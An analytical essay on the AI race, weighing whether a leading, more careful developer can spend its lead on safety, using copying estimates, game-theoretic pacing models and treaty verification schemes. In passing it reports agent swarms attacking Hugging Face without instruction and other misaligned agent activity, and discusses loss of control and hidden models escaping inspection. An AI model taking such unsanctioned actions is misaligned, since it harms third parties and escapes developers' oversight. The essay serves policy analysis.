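A competitor that is far enough ahead can slow down and still finish first. In *Racing to the Precipice*, when all the teams know each other's capabilities, the best team can afford as much safety as its lead allows and no more. The same idea supports an argument for racing that appeals to many people who worry about AI: the more careful side should get ahead, stay ahead, and use its lead to take its time once the systems become dangerous. The argument has four premises:

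1. The side that leads is more careful than its rivals.
2. It can keep its lead until the dangerous stage.
3. It will then slow down and spend the lead on safety.
4. The months it gains are enough to make the systems safe.

### The argument in its proponents' words

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expected AI systems to take over AI research and compress years of progress into a short period. If the United States entered that period about level with China, he argued, it would have no margin for safety. With a lead of two years instead of two months, it could give up part of the lead to do extra work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. He therefore wanted American laboratories to protect their secrets much better, because theft of those secrets would erase the lead.

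In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for starting to slow down now. Training and technical progress would continue, but companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, so studying them would have taught researchers little about alignment risks. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from present models about what goes wrong. If slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities, and developers spent it on alignment, he believes they could greatly reduce the risk.

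According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical reply to the essay, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, those projects could pull ahead. He expects such projects to run alignment risks that American companies are preventing. Even if the projects avoided those risks, he thinks they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. To that end, he would end sales of advanced chips to China, crack down on smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation.

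In November, Amodei again rejected stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). By then he had delayed the main training run of Anthropic's next model by six weeks. Freedom Bunker reports that he called the delay very substantial because the leading American laboratories are usually only a few months apart and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months.

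### Is the careful side ahead?

Amodei's own essay contains some of the best evidence against his claim that American companies are preventing the alignment risks. He wrote it partly because of an incident in the summer of 2026, one of his two reasons, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. This doesn't show that Chinese laboratories are more careful, because their weaker systems can do less damage and they may have had incidents they didn't disclose. But showing that the leading side is more careful would require comparing the two sides, and nobody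 seems to have done that well.

How long a careful developer can slow down also depends on which rivals it is ahead of. Suppose Anthropic leads a less careful American laboratory by two months and a Chinese one by eight. Acting alone, Anthropic can slow down by only two months before the other American laboratory catches up. A law could slow every American laboratory by eight months before the Chinese one caught up with Anthropic. The argument therefore supports domestic regulation much better than it supports one company's effort to stay in front.

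Bauschard asks which kind of lead matters, since the United States might have the best model while China has more robots, factories and systems in daily use. This is a serious objection to judging military power by model rankings alone. For buying time, the relevant lead is narrower. It is the time until a rival can build a system that people might lose control of, which depends mainly on models and the chips to run them.

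### What copying leaves of a lead

Suppose a leader is six months ahead when its systems become dangerous, and that making them safe would take 12 months of work. It halts capability research and does nothing but safety work until its rival draws level. Even if the rival copies nothing, the leader gets through only half the work. Copying makes the position worse:

| Share of the lead that the rival copies | Lead left (months) | Share of the safety work the leader completes | Speed-up that would let it finish |
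|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 50% | 2 times |
| One third | 4 | 33% | 3 times |
| Half | 3 | 25% | 4 times |
| Two thirds | 2 | 17% | 6 times |

A leader that slows down gains no more time than one that halts. At half speed, it takes 12 months to use up a six-month lead, but it makes six months of progress in that time, so it still delays the next stage by six months.

Copying already seems to erase about half of the United States' lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* relies on an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP calculates that China recovers about 6.5 of those months through distillation (training models on the outputs of stronger ones), though there is little evidence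 for that number. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the measured lag of about seven months between public releases. ChinaTalk suspects that copying saves China more than 6.5 months, because followers also hear which techniques work and buy older training data at a fraction of the original price.

A leader that stops also gives its followers nothing new to copy. On IFP's figures, a Chinese laboratory would catch up with a halted American one after about 6.5 months by copying existing work, but it would need its own research to go further. That research alone would take about 13 months to reach the same point, so the United States would lead or tie for about 13 months if the copied systems did not speed up China's research. They probably would, so the actual period is likely to be shorter. The 6.5-month mark matters more for safety, because a second developer would then have a dangerous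 system even if it had not overtaken the first.

ChinaTalk is more hopeful, concluding that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the lead than most people think. It also considers having laboratories build at full speed but wait longer before releasing each model. If copying American models gains China six months, and American laboratories hold their models for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the real gap might even widen. The delay gives American laboratories more time to test each model before release, but it doesn't slow the growth of capabilities inside the laboratory, where an AI system would build its successor.

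Laboratories can also try to stop the copying directly. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this and related measures have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. Coding is hard to protect because a model's edits and test runs remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden, and a copier can check the code by running it. In one campaign that Anthropic disclosed in February, the Chinese company MiniMax had about 13 million exchanges with Claude, focusing on agentic coding. Chinese developers may therefore be doing most of their copying in coding, the skill that contributes most to automated AI research.

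Theft would damage a lead more than distillation would. Parrack calls the American lead functionally illusory if a rival can take most of it overnight by stealing weights or algorithmic secrets. He cites a 2024 RAND report to argue that laboratories are not on track to withstand state espionage, and he favors slowing down partly to give them time to improve security. Amodei gives security as one purpose of his six-week delay. Using a month of the lead to improve security may be worthwhile even for someone who cares only about staying ahead.

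### A lead in chips instead of months

A lead measured in months is gone once the leader has used it. Parrack argues that America's real advantage is its computing power, which is about nine times China's and which America can keep using year after year. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when the two laboratories have equally capable AI systems. The speedup is less than 3.5 times because research does not divide neatly into parallel tasks.

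On these figures, the American laboratory could match its counterpart's speed with about 29% of its computing power (1 ÷ 3.5) and use the other 71% for safety, security and customers. If it used 57% for research, which is twice its counterpart's computing power, it would still do research about 1.4 times as fast, assuming the same relation holds. It could therefore slow down a good deal to work on safety and still stay ahead.

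Parrack adds that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, including military ones. If China put half its computing power into research and the United States put in the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left over (8.5 units to China's 0.5). If four American laboratories each matched the Chinese effort separately, the ratio would still be 14.

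Pooling is a more serious problem. The 3.5 to 1 ratio compares single laboratories, so a Chinese project that pooled 3.5 times the computing power one Chinese laboratory has now would eliminate the American laboratory's advantage in speed. Parrack lists this among the objections to his own argument, along with the possibility that export controls fail. The United States has the chips for a pooled project of its own, but its laboratories are competitors, and merging their research would need the government's help or at least its permission.

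The advantage is also hard to maintain politically. NDTV reports that the Trump administration has been open to selling China some advanced chips and held back from harsher measures against smuggling and distillation. One reason is that China can restrict exports of rare earths, which the United States needs for missiles and drones. Chinese companies can also rent American chips in South-East Asian data centres.

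Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the chip advantage is large enough that safety measures are no threat to the lead. It estimates that ten times as much computing power is worth one to two years, and argues that the effect of safety measures is so small by comparison that even its direction is uncertain. At the growth rates given earlier, a tenfold advantage is worth about 11 months, near the bottom of that range. The conclusion is plausible for tests and reporting rules, but it can't readily be extended to a halt of several months, which would use up a large part of even a two-year lead.

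### Are the months enough?

Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but says that the United States is rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. If democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, they gain at most a year, and only by giving up the whole lead. To gain more time, they would have to extend their lead, or China would have to slow down too. Amodei pursues both, through chip controls and international coordination, so his argument is consistent, but it depends on at least one of them succeeding.

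The AI Futures Project, whose estimates Gan used, thinks a year or two would be far too little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes that getting the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. Both this view and Amodei's belief that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk are judgements about how hard alignment is, which no experiment has settled.

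Lifland also reports how much time particular measures would gain according to the group's model of AI progress. For waiting periods before a new model may help with AI research, it gives these median delays, with wide uncertainty:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants as law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
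| 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The waiting periods would have to stay in force throughout the acceleration. The estimate for the 60- to 90-day wait also generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

Anthropic's six-week training delay has a much smaller effect. In the same model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, though Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates the effect. The delay could still help if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make the new AI model more secure. But because it barely slows Anthropic down, it uses up little of the company's lead and gives safety researchers little extra time before dangerous capabilities arrive.

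Faster research makes the shortage of time worse. In the earlier example, where research triples in speed, the leader's lead of 12 research-months lasts only four calendar months if the leader halts. Safety researchers who still work at the old pace get four months of work done, the same as they would have without any acceleration.

### Whether AI speeds up safety research too

A short lead could be enough if AI systems did safety research as fast as they did capability research. In the table above, a leader with three months left could finish 12 months of safety work if the work went four times as fast. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against dangerous AI, and other companies also plan to have AI accelerate safety research. Lifland calls these plans nebulous and, even taking them into account, doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high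 confidence how to align superintelligence.

Bottlenecks limit how much AI can speed up safety work, just as they do for capability research. Suppose half of the 12 months is coding and running experiments, which AI makes ten times as fast, and half is judgement that people still have to supply. The work then takes 6.6 months, slightly more than a six-month lead allows. If AI also made the judgement twice as fast, the work would take 3.6 months.

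Safety research may contain more of the slow kind of work, because its results are harder to check. A developer can test a model's coding ability by running its code and counting the failures, but it has no such test for whether the model would resist correction once it was much more capable, because that situation has not arisen yet. Researchers who don't know whether a system is aligned also have to check its alignment research with particular care, which takes human time.

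If safety research lags behind capability research, the shortfall grows throughout the acceleration. Suppose each research-month of capability progress requires one research-month of safety work, and AI makes capability research three times as fast but safety research only 1.8 times as fast. The laboratory then falls another 1.2 research-months behind on safety every month. If it halted capability research for six months, it could do 10.8 research-months of safety work, enough to make up the shortfall from nine months of acceleration. With a three-month lead, it could make up the shortfall from only four and a half months. A leader that waits too long to slow down may be unable to catch up on safety before its lead runs out.

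A laboratory can shift this balance deliberately. Anthropic exempts safety work from its 14-day wait, so its safety researchers can use a new model two weeks before its capability researchers can. A laboratory could also give safety research more of its computing power. Parrack estimates that research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. If that holds for safety research, raising its share from 6% to 71% would make it about 3.5 times as fast, and 12 months of work would take about three and a half. This calculation is optimistic, since safety research may be limited more by a shortage of good ideas and trusted reviewers than by a shortage of chips. *When AI builds itself Anthropic Institute linkpost*, an online discussion of Anthropic's essay, quotes the company as saying that how the alignment problem gets solved, or fails to get solved, is one of the things it is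 least certain about.

### Would a leader stop?

A laboratory or government in the lead has reasons to keep going even if it planned to stop. A laboratory near the dangerous stage is also close to its most valuable products, and a government may want to protect the lead itself. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump opposes a slowdown, arguing that the United States cannot risk losing its lead and that "whoever wins AI wins". Someone who believes this will be reluctant to give up any of that lead. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but the company would be making that judgment itself, with a great deal of money at stake.

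The wartime race to build an atomic bomb is the best-known example of a leader discovering how far ahead it was. Scientists in Britain and the United States pressed for a bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. The German army had concluded by early 1942 that its research would not produce a weapon in time to affect the war, but the Allies did not know this. In November 1944, an Allied scientific mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project around then because it had lost its original purpose. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August 1945.

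One case cannot establish how leaders generally behave, and this one differs from AI. The United States was still at war with Japan, and by 1944 its scientists did not expect the bomb to destroy its makers. A state that feared losing control of its own AI would have a stronger reason to stop. But the example shows that a programme can continue after the race that justified it has ended, and that a leader may have a large lead for years without knowing it, and so be unable to use it.

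A cautious state will use less of its lead for safety work if it is unsure how far behind its rival is. Suppose intelligence analysts think the rival is three, six or nine months behind, each equally likely. If the leader halts for six months, the average of these estimates, there is a one in three chance that the rival will catch up after three months and then pull ahead. A leader that will not risk falling behind can therefore halt for only three months. If the true lead is nine months, better information about the rival could allow up to six more months of safety work.

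### What followers do

The argument says a lot about the leader and little about its rivals, although a follower can also end the race by using a risky system. Suppose a follower could deploy a system today that would win if it worked. Alternatively, it could finish its safety work first, which would make the system safe but might let the leader win in the meantime. With the payoffs from *Racing to the Precipice*, where enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's success, the follower does better to deploy at once if

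risk of disaster < chance that the leader wins in the meantime × enmity

If the leader has an 80% chance of winning and enmity is 0.5, the follower accepts any risk of disaster below 40%. If enmity is only 0.1, it accepts at most 8%. A follower that considers disaster much worse than defeat accepts less risk. If disaster counts as −9 instead of 0, the 40% limit falls to 4%.

A growing lead makes a hostile follower more reckless, because the follower is sure to lose if it is cautious. The danger ends only when the follower is so far behind that it has no powerful system to deploy. The most dangerous follower is close enough to have such a system but too far behind to expect to win carefully. Theft can put a state that is far behind in that position overnight. A halt by the leader gives the follower less reason to gamble, but only if the follower can see the halt and knows it now has a better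 chance of winning without taking risks.

The New Indian Express column *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies the model by Roussel and colleagues to Amodei's essay. The columnist calls the essay "a Subversion document", after the outcome in which the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. Amodei wants to slow America down while widening its lead, and relies on chip controls to keep the follower from taking advantage of the slowdown. The columnist argues that in the model, a follower stops racing when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, rather than when it has fewer chips. Yet Amodei gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing.

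The formulas support the columnist's claim about the follower's choice. In this model, chip controls don't give the follower a reason to stop, but they make its racing much less dangerous. In the earlier example, the follower had a 12% chance of winning if both paused, and raced unless it thought a catastrophe was more than about 3.6 times as bad as winning was good. Suppose chip controls cut that chance to 1%, and racing still multiplied its odds by the same factor. The threshold would rise to about 4.1, making the follower slightly more inclined to race, but its chance of winning against a pausing leader would fall from 38% to about 4%. With a 15% risk of losing control if it won, the chance of catastrophe would fall from nearly 6% to under 1%.

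### Does seeking a lead provoke the race?

Amodei accepts part of this criticism. He calls his strategy for Anthropic a race to the top, in which a leading company shows that safe practices are possible and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. He admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic thereby induces others to race to superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. He thinks this is a bad deal because he considers those practices woefully inadequate. He also points out that Amodei thinks a company can set an example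 from second place.

The effect reaches China too. In September 2026, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, explained in a personal blog post why he keeps working on AI that he expects to take over his speciality. He wrote that other companies would build the same thing if he slowed down. He especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and compared this to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* reports that comments in China's online tech communities were overwhelmingly supportive. Liu speaks for neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government, but his reasoning mirrors the American argument, with Anthropic as the careless rival that must not come first. If each side believes it is the careful one, Tan's saviour premium gives both an extra reason to race.

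Bauschard adds that an overwhelming American lead might give China a reason to act before the lead became permanent. He also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that powerful AI may escape its makers' control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey the state. This criticism is only partly fair, since Amodei fears both that Chinese projects might lose control of AI and that they might succeed and dominate others. It applies more strongly to anyone who assumes that the United States would control the AI it built if it won the race.

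### The reply that stopping helps the careless

The usual answer to these critics is that the race would continue even if the leader stopped. Anthropic makes this argument in *When AI builds itself*, warning that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it only let the least careful developers catch up. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* takes restraint seriously but similarly warns that it could unwisely give up ground to authoritarian regimes. Its main concern is that many international schemes for restraint would also concentrate power and centralize control of AI development. People who want a halt have to weigh those dangers against the danger of AI itself.

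This reply is a strong argument against a permanent halt by one side. It is a much weaker argument against the leader slowing down by less than its lead, because a leader that is eight months ahead and gives up four is still ahead. It also does not justify going at full speed until the last moment, unless the leader can be confident of recognising that moment and stopping in time. Finally, the reply assumes that the followers would carry on as before, but ChinaTalk's figures suggest that Chinese developers would find progress harder with no new American models to copy.

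Lifland would accept more risk of losing the lead to get an agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. Even then, he would go as slowly as possible without losing to China, while trying to slow China down. This fallback is close to Amodei's main proposal, but they disagree about whether the United States should first find out if China would stop too.

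## When rivals can hold each other to a slower pace

A leader that slows down alone can delay only by the length of its lead without being overtaken. If its rival slows down too, that limit disappears, but each state then has a reason to cheat. If the choice of whether to start first is a prisoner's dilemma and the states make it only once, nothing deters them from starting, because neither can respond later to what the other did. If they face the choice repeatedly, each can make its restraint depend on the other's past behavior.

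Suppose two states face the earlier prisoner's dilemma every month, in which mutual restraint is worth 0 to each state, racing alone 4.5 and racing together −8. Each holds back until it sees the other race, then races forever. Game theorists call this strategy a *grim trigger*. A state that cheats gains 4.5 this month and loses 8 in every later month. If it values each month at a fraction p of the month before, cheating is worthwhile only when p is below 0.36. A government has a low p if it is impatient or expects the contest to end soon.

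A state gains more from cheating when detection is slow. If its rival takes three months to notice the racing, the cheating state collects 4.5 three times before the punishment starts, and p has to be at least 0.71 for restraint to hold. If detection takes a year, p has to be at least 0.92. The trigger also fails to deter cheating if a short period of it is enough to win outright, since a state with a decisive advantage need not fear the punishment that follows.

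### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh apply this reasoning to two AI firms. Each firm can develop at any speed from 0, a pause, to 1, full speed, and can change its speed at any time. The *safety threshold*, the highest capability that current safety knowledge can handle, rises at a steady speed g, below 1. When the more capable firm exceeds this threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster that may grow with the size of the gap, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

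Until then, each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at a rate α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it at a smaller rate β. Firms that pace themselves develop at speed g, which keeps them level with the threshold.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, each firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1 if both race and at half that rate if both pace. Pacing together therefore lowers each firm's profit growth by 0.5. Slowing down alone lowers a firm's profit growth by 1.0, because the firm gives up half of its own contribution while its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. The firms weigh these losses against the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the actual hazard, which may rise.

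| Effective hazard | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing and pacing |
| Above 1.0 | Pacing, but not racing in all circumstances |

In general, the lower boundary is (1 − g) × (α − β) and the upper boundary is (1 − g) × α. Below the lower boundary, a firm loses more from slower growth than it gains in safety from pacing, so either firm would break away. Above the upper boundary, a firm with a lead does better to drop back to the threshold for a while, even if its rival never stops racing, because the risk comes from the leader's capability. Between the two boundaries, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, as in a stag hunt.

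Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which the leader is exactly on the threshold and 0.1 units of capability ahead. If the leader paces while the follower races, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the follower then keeps racing and the leader joins in, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The leader should therefore race against this rival, because the brief gain in safety from pacing doesn't make up for losing its lead, and it ends up with 1.5% less. If the follower instead began pacing once it caught up, the leader would earn about 0.37 by the same formulas, and it should slow down.

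Faster safety progress lowers both boundaries. At g = 0.5, a constant hazard of 0.45 leaves only racing stable. Raising g to 0.8 lowers the boundaries to 0.2 and 0.4, so the same hazard is high enough for a leader to slow down even against a rival that races regardless. If the hazard grows during a race, patience also favours pacing, because patient firms give more weight to dangers that come late.

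For hazards that never exceed the upper boundary, Fudenberg and Koh prove that a grim trigger can sustain permanent pacing if and only if both firms prefer pacing together to racing together. This is hopeful because it requires no regulator, but each firm must be able to see its rival's progress immediately. Nobody has measured the hazard, so it is also unclear which of the model's three ranges real laboratories are in.

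### Models that rivals cannot see

Because laboratories use their best models internally before releasing them, Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between when a firm builds a model and when its rival can see it. A firm that cheats can race unseen for the whole delay. When its rival responds, the cheating firm has a lead equal to the delay times 1 − g, and it keeps that lead even if the rival races from then on.

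In the middle range, pacing therefore survives only if the delay is short enough. Using their formula, with a hazard that is constant above the threshold and the discount rate of 3 from their example, the limits are:

| Hazard | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| Above 1.0 | Any |

One unit of time here is how long a racing firm takes to add one unit of capability, so the limits don't translate directly into months. They do show that firms need the quickest information about each other when the danger is moderate. At a hazard of 0.9, a firm could hide its work for 0.61 units of time before cheating became worthwhile, but at 0.6 the limit was only 0.09. Openness makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because both firms racing is still an equilibrium at every delay. A firm that slows down alone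 from a tie leaves its rival to create the risk anyway.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the laboratory. The evaluator would shorten the delay even if the models stayed private.

Automated research makes any given delay in detecting cheating more dangerous, because the cheating laboratory can make more progress before it is caught. Suppose two laboratories agree to work at half the unaided human pace, and one secretly works at full pace on models that it hides for three months. It gains 1.5 research-months on the other. If AI triples both the full pace and the agreed pace, it gains 4.5. If AI triples only the full pace, because safety work hasn't sped up and the agreed pace has to stay the same, it gains 7.5. In that last case, the other laboratory would have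 to discover the cheating within about 18 days to limit the gain to 1.5 research-months.

The model may understate this problem. It assumes that a hidden AI system creates neither profit nor risk until its release, and it caps every firm's speed at 1. A real laboratory can use a hidden system to build the next one, so its lead may grow faster the longer it stays secret. A hidden system can also cause a disaster inside the laboratory.

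### From firms to states

Fudenberg and Koh model profit-maximising firms, and say only in a footnote that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. States should find pacing easier in one respect. The firms in the model lose only their future profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if they also counted any of the harm to society.

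States may also mind a rival's progress more than firms do. If this raises β from 1 to 1.9, the lower boundary falls from 0.5 to 0.05 while the upper one stays at 1.0. Racing together then gains each state almost nothing, so even a small hazard makes mutual restraint the better outcome. But racing remains stable between the two boundaries, so over this wider range of hazards the result depends on what each state believes about the other. States can also hide what they are doing better than firms can, so they would have to let each other inspect their work.

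### What inspectors could check

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes *verification* as one party's ability to attest to another's actions. Hardware is the easiest part of AI to verify. Only a few companies can design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and rivals can use satellites to look for the buildings and the heat they give off.

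Inspectors can visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras to check that none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that states could do this immediately if they gave inspectors access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also considers inspections possible now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. It cites an assessment that the most demanding audits are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". These would involve short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception.

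A chip's response time could also help to prove its location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a method in which trusted servers at known places send a chip a message and time its reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. This method is less invasive than an inspection but much newer. American export controls offer a chance to test it before a wider agreement depends on it.

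The same chips can serve customers or train a stronger model, so counting and locating them doesn't show how they are being used. Under one proposal in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), developers would give inspectors the code for training runs on monitored chips, and the inspectors would check it for forbidden new methods. Inspectors could also check the training data. If the agreement restricted the use of AI-written text, for example, they could run software to detect it.

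Checking everything would be slow, so *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes random checks. The operator of a data centre first commits to a record of what its chips computed. Inspectors then pick entries at random and have them recomputed on separate machines. If they check 1% of the entries, and a secret training run requires 500 false entries, they have about a 0.7% chance of missing all 500. The system would also cut the data centre off from outside networks and periodically wipe the machines' memory, making it harder to build up a new model between checks.

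### What they could miss

Ideas are much harder to inspect than chips. A better training method may fit into a few pages, and satellites can't detect its discovery. Inspectors can review training runs only on chips they know about, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* acknowledges that such reviews can't prevent algorithmic progress in secret data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, discusses the wider difficulty of verifying negative claims. A country that shows inspectors every data centre it has declared still can't prove that it has no others.

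Algorithmic progress also weakens any limit based on hardware. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today will take about 1,200 in four years. An agreement that only inspected clusters above a fixed size would therefore miss increasingly dangerous systems each year. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of chip tracking and enforcement, leaves ordinary processors and consumer graphics cards outside its scope and says further research is needed to determine whether they could be used for violations.

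The limit may erode more slowly during an agreement. New methods come largely from experiments on many chips, so inspectors who control the large clusters also slow the discovery of new methods. Automated research may even be easier to contain than human research, because AI researchers need chips to think as well as to test their ideas. But a secret programme staffed by AI systems needs fewer people, so it has fewer potential whistleblowers.

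More intrusive inspection would catch more cheating but could expose more secrets. An inspector who understands a new training method well enough to forbid it may understand it well enough to copy it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty and lists leaks through verification among the treaty's drawbacks, along with the loss of the American lead. It still recommends the treaty on the grounds that racing towards superintelligence is more dangerous. A government that doubts this is unlikely to accept the risk of leaks.

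### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 under the name Plan A, describes year by year an agreement through which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its six authors and a former OpenAI researcher, told Axios for *First look* (2026) that a delay "gives society more time to prepare" and to solve the problems that superintelligence would bring.

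*Introducing Plan A*, an unofficial account by a contributor, explains how the agreement is meant to work between governments that expect each other to cheat. The United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips and send auditors to the factories. They would trace existing chips by checking sales records and looking for large data centres, then move the chips to licensed data centres, called *whitesites*, where each side could audit what the other is doing. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready.

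Companies keep training models at these sites, but only up to a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s the countries stop raising it at about the level of the best human experts and put these systems to work on alignment. The authors think China might agree because it shares the worry about losing control and is currently behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Because a tie would also end the US lead, the deal is harder to sell in Washington.

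AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. It assumes that China hides the other 1.5% and uses them to build the most dangerous military AI it can, and calculates that these chips would need more than ten years to bring about an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. A rough check also suggests that so few chips are a limited threat. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, a programme with 1.5% of a country's chips works at about 12% of full speed, so in five years it makes about seven months of full-speed progress.

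That check doesn't account for better algorithms. If efficiency kept improving at the same threefold yearly rate, then in a little under four years 1.5% of a country's chips could do what all of them do now. The estimate of more than a decade therefore seems to depend on the agreement both slowing algorithmic progress and locating chips. Plan A would also make AI research public, which would prevent either side from hiding a discovery at an audited site but would give a hidden site access to everyone else's work.

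The plan has a time limit partly for these reasons. *Introducing Plan A* predicts that dangerous systems will eventually run on hardware small enough to hide anywhere, and that no agreement of this kind can work after that. It also warns that agreements break down. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The American and Russian limits on strategic nuclear weapons lasted for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and the treaty expired in 2026.

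### An agreement with a clock

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends the earlier model of racing laboratories to two countries to test how long a pause like the one in Plan A could last. The follower starts six months behind and at first gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. If both countries stop capability research but continue safety research, the gap stays the same and the pause can last longer.

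In the model, a race between the two countries carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. As in Gan's earlier paper, the risk of an unrestrained race is an assumption. A 12-month pause by both countries lowers the chance to 27%, a 24-month pause to 7% and a 36-month pause to 2.3%. These reductions assume that the danger ends once the first country finishes, for example because its AI systems can then defend against everyone else's. If the other country goes on to finish its own programme, the chance is still 79% after a 24-month pause.

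Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it advances in secret and its rival doesn't respond in time, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. Monitoring may reveal a secret programme before it catches up with the leader, which has paused. In that case, the other country restarts its research, and the country that cheated gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

Monitoring doesn't need to be very reliable to deter cheating, so it can work even if inspectors can't find everything. With a 32% chance of being caught in time, a secret programme is worth (0.32 × 1.0) + (0.68 × 3.2), or about 2.5, the same as keeping to the agreement. A government that cares about the worst case will find this less reassuring, because a rival that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

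The difficulty grows during the pause because both countries go on building data centres, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips and catches up sooner. The other country has less time to find it, and both have to pay for more intensive monitoring:

| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
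|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, although the gap in capability has not changed. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and if the cost doubles, the countries never agree. If a country needs two months to restart its research after an alarm, the agreement lasts only 10.9 months. If both countries also commit to the same verified safety research, it lasts 25.5 months, because a safer pause is worth more to each.

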